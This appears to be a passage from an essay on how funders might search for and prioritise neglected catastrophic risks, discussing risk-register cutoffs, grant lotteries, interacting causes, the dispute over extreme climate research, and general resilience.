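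Ranking also requires some idea of probability. For their 2020 review, Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 likelihood estimates for 13 kinds of existential hazard. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion without a specific model, data or argument behind it, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues rated the methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and none did well on all four. The best included large scientific models that researchers adapt to study catastrophes, and structured expert panels, but small teams would struggle to use either.

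These ratings are informal and don't measure accuracy, but they fit a search done in stages. A researcher with $20,000 can do a rough calculation, $500,000 is enough for a structured panel, and probably only a $10 million programme would have the money and skill to adapt a large model. Training helps at every stage, because people can learn in a few hours to judge how uncertain they are. But even the best forecasters in a large American project were much less accurate when predicting events more than a year ahead.

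### What a risk register leaves out

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It lists 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and groups the least likely in a single band for likelihoods below 0.2%. For each risk, officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes.

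The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published part of an earlier guide to the classified assessment, which gives a numerical cutoff. In general, officials needed evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that the event would occur in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. They kept the scenarios that failed on a list for later review. (The guide also writes the cutoff as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low.)

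A cutoff of 1 in 100,000 a year is reasonable for emergency planning, but it is a poor guide to what deserves study. Suppose a danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real and, if it is real, a 1-in-1,000 chance of striking each year. Its annual probability is 1 in a million, so officials would leave it out of their emergency plans. But it is 100 times more likely to strike over a century than the danger in the earlier example, where research could save a life for about $7,000.

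Two of the other rules would exclude even more of the far-fetched dangers. Officials could leave out a scenario if there was too little evidence to assess it, as there is for most new technologies. The event also had to be a credible possibility within two years, so mirror bacteria, which are probably at least a decade away, would be excluded however much harm they could do. In the 2023 debate, a member of the House of Lords committee that had studied extreme risks said the system was biased against unlikely disasters with a high impact. The 2026 register covers accidents and natural hazards up to five years ahead, which helps, but a government that wants early warning of new technologies needs a separate list for research.

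### Drawing lots

If panels can't reliably tell the twentieth-best scenario from the sixtieth, choosing between them by lottery may lose very little. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at CSER, has argued for funding some research this way. In a computer simulation he published in 2019, researchers explore a landscape in which higher ground represents more valuable discoveries. Reviewers send them to places that look high from explored ground, while a lottery scatters them more widely. On large landscapes, funding that included a random element did significantly better than peer review. Like the models Currie uses to discuss creativity, the simulation shows how good ideas can be missed but doesn't measure how often that happens.

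Several funders have tried partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for grants meant to support unconventional ideas. Reviewers first reject proposals that aren't sound or original enough, and the council draws lots among the rest. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% of the 126 who replied supported a lottery for these grants, but only 40% supported one for other grants. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. The British Academy, which introduced a partial lottery for small grants in 2022, has reported more applications and a more diverse group of winners.

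These results suggest that researchers will tolerate a lottery and that it may be fairer, but there is still little evidence on whether lotteries produce better research. Lotteries should eventually make this easier to test, because winners can be compared fairly with losers from the same draw.

In the invented example, the funder could give 14 of the 20 studies to the highest-ranked scenarios and choose the other six by lottery from the next 60. A real danger in that middle group would have a 10% chance of a study instead of none. The lottery should come after a check for information hazards and after the first look, so that the $500,000 studies don't go to scenarios such as magic. A lottery could also help the funder avoid a reputation trap, because the funder wouldn't have to claim that an odd scenario was one of the best. Some funders use "golden tickets" for a similar purpose, letting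 each reviewer choose one proposal to fund even if the others disagree, but neither method can help a scenario that nobody was willing to submit.

### Slow and interacting causes

A list of 200 scenarios may also contain the wrong kind of danger. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers concentrate too much on single events that could directly kill everyone. Civilisation might instead collapse slowly through several problems, none of them catastrophic by itself. They describe risk as the product of a hazard and people's vulnerability and exposure to it. If a volcano darkens the sky, for example, the number of deaths also depends on how much food people have stored and how many countries rely on the same harvests.

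Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could help the police catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also strengthen a totalitarian government, or reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons and so make a first strike more tempting. A researcher studying only the pandemic would count the surveillance as an improvement. They also worry that politicians will seize on a simple technical fix for a dramatic danger and neglect harder problems. Research on mass extinctions gives their view some support. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite work suggesting that ecosystems had already become less resilient before apparently sudden events, such as asteroid strikes, destroyed them.

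Interactions between scenarios are hard to cover because they multiply much faster than the scenarios themselves. Two hundred scenarios make 19,900 pairs, and a $20,000 first look at every pair would cost almost $400 million. Also, no one can test a claim as vague as "everything affects everything else." A scenario with several causes should therefore have to name each link, just as a simple one has to name its mechanism.

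A more practical approach is to start with systems people can't do without, such as food and electricity, and ask what could make each of them fail. Avin and colleagues proposed classifying catastrophic risks this way in 2018. If ten scenarios would all destroy the power grid, researchers can study the effects once instead of ten times. They can then treat slow changes as reasons a system is getting weaker. The British government now does some of this. Eight of the 95 entries in its 2026 register are linked scenarios, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 longer-term problems separately.

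### The dispute over extreme climate change

Climate scientists disagree about whether their field gives too little or too much attention to extreme outcomes. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, and colleagues argued that it gives too little, and called for more research on whether climate change could cause mass deaths, the collapse of societies or even human extinction. Part of their evidence came from Florian Jehn and colleagues, who had counted the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports and found that warming of 3°C or more came up less often than its probability would justify.

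Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that extreme scenarios were already over-represented. They examined emissions scenarios, particularly RCP8.5, in which the world burns far more coal and warms by more than 4°C by 2100. Scientists have used it in thousands of papers, often to represent where the world was heading, although its emissions looked less and less plausible.

Both counts can be correct, because they measure different things. A paper that uses RCP8.5 to predict wheat yields counts as research on an extreme scenario, even if it never considers a famine. A search for temperatures would miss that paper if it never states one. Neither count measures how much researchers have studied wars, mass hunger or the collapse of governments, which could also happen at lower levels of warming if societies are fragile.

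A better test is to compare predictions with what happened, as Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues did in 2013. They concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Between 1993 and 2006, for example, the sea rose by about 3.3 mm a year, while the IPCC's best estimate had been less than 2 mm. Brysse and colleagues suggested that scientists value restraint and fear that a dramatic claim will make them look unscientific. But these examples don't show that every prediction was too mild. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues studied 17 past projections of global temperature in 2020 and found that 14 were consistent with later measurements, after allowing for differences between expected and actual emissions.

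More recent work partly supports each side. In 2025, a group led by Detlef van Vuuren set out plans for the next round of international climate simulations. The highest scenario has lower emissions than RCP8.5, which supports Burgess and colleagues on emissions. In the same year, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, announced £81 million for research on early warning of climate tipping points, such as rapid melting of the Greenland ice sheet. This is closer to what Kemp and colleagues wanted. A funder could accept both arguments by paying for fewer studies that assume very high emissions and more on how societies might fail at the levels of warming scientists consider plausible.

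### Present harms

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. They ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential danger from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This supports Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply to the complaint, but the experiments didn't test whether work on the two kinds of danger competes for money and specialists.

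Suppose 40 of the 200 scenarios concern engineered diseases, and only 20 people are qualified to judge them. If each scenario needs two reviewers, every specialist has to assess four. If each assessment takes a week, all 20 lose a month of work on ordinary diseases. The price of the first looks doesn't include this lost research time. The funder could reduce it by asking less specialised researchers to remove the obvious failures before the specialists see the list.

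The $34 million could instead save about 6,800 people if it went to charities that distribute mosquito nets, which can save a life for roughly $5,000. The staged search catches half of the real dangers on its list. If a response would then halve the chance that everyone dies, the search saves more lives on average than the nets as long as there is more than about a 1-in-300,000 chance that one of the 200 dangers is real and would otherwise kill all 8 billion people. That is a low bar, but the calculation leaves out false alarms. The $50 billion for one needless response could have saved 10 million people if spent on nets.

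This comparison also covers the whole list at once, but a sensible funder looks at the most promising scenarios first. The next 200 will usually be weaker and may share many of their mechanisms with those already studied. The funder should stop when another first look is worth less than the nets, even if the search as a whole has been well worth the money.

### Preparing for dangers nobody has named

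General resilience means being able to withstand or recover from many different disasters. It can help even when every stage of the search has failed, because stored food is useful whether a volcano, a war or a crop disease ruins the harvest. The British government plans partly on this basis, preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeping national stockpiles and expert response teams.

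Suppose researchers have identified dangers that make up half of the total risk, and the largest makes up 6% of the total. Halving that danger would reduce total risk by 3%. Resilience measures that made every disaster, known or unknown, 5% less likely to destroy civilisation would reduce it by 5%. Such measures are therefore most valuable when people expect the search to miss a great deal, as they should if researchers overlook half of the real dangers on their list and never consider others.

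But the same preparation won't work against every danger. A mirror bacterium that infected crops as well as people could spoil harvests for longer than any food store would last. Stockpiles are no use against a disaster that kills everyone quickly. An AI system working against people might exploit the networks they were relying on to recover.

Resilience is also hard to maintain, because spare capacity looks wasteful in a normal year. The Hazards Forum, a British engineering body, told a parliamentary inquiry that choosing efficiency over resilience can erode the protection people need against rare disasters. A budget for "resilience" can also be vague, so funders should ask which systems it will keep running and for how long.

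Planners can also use far-fetched scenarios to test their preparations. A two-month food reserve might seem ample for floods and cyberattacks, but planners who tested it against several years of failed harvests would find they also needed a way to grow food without much sunlight.
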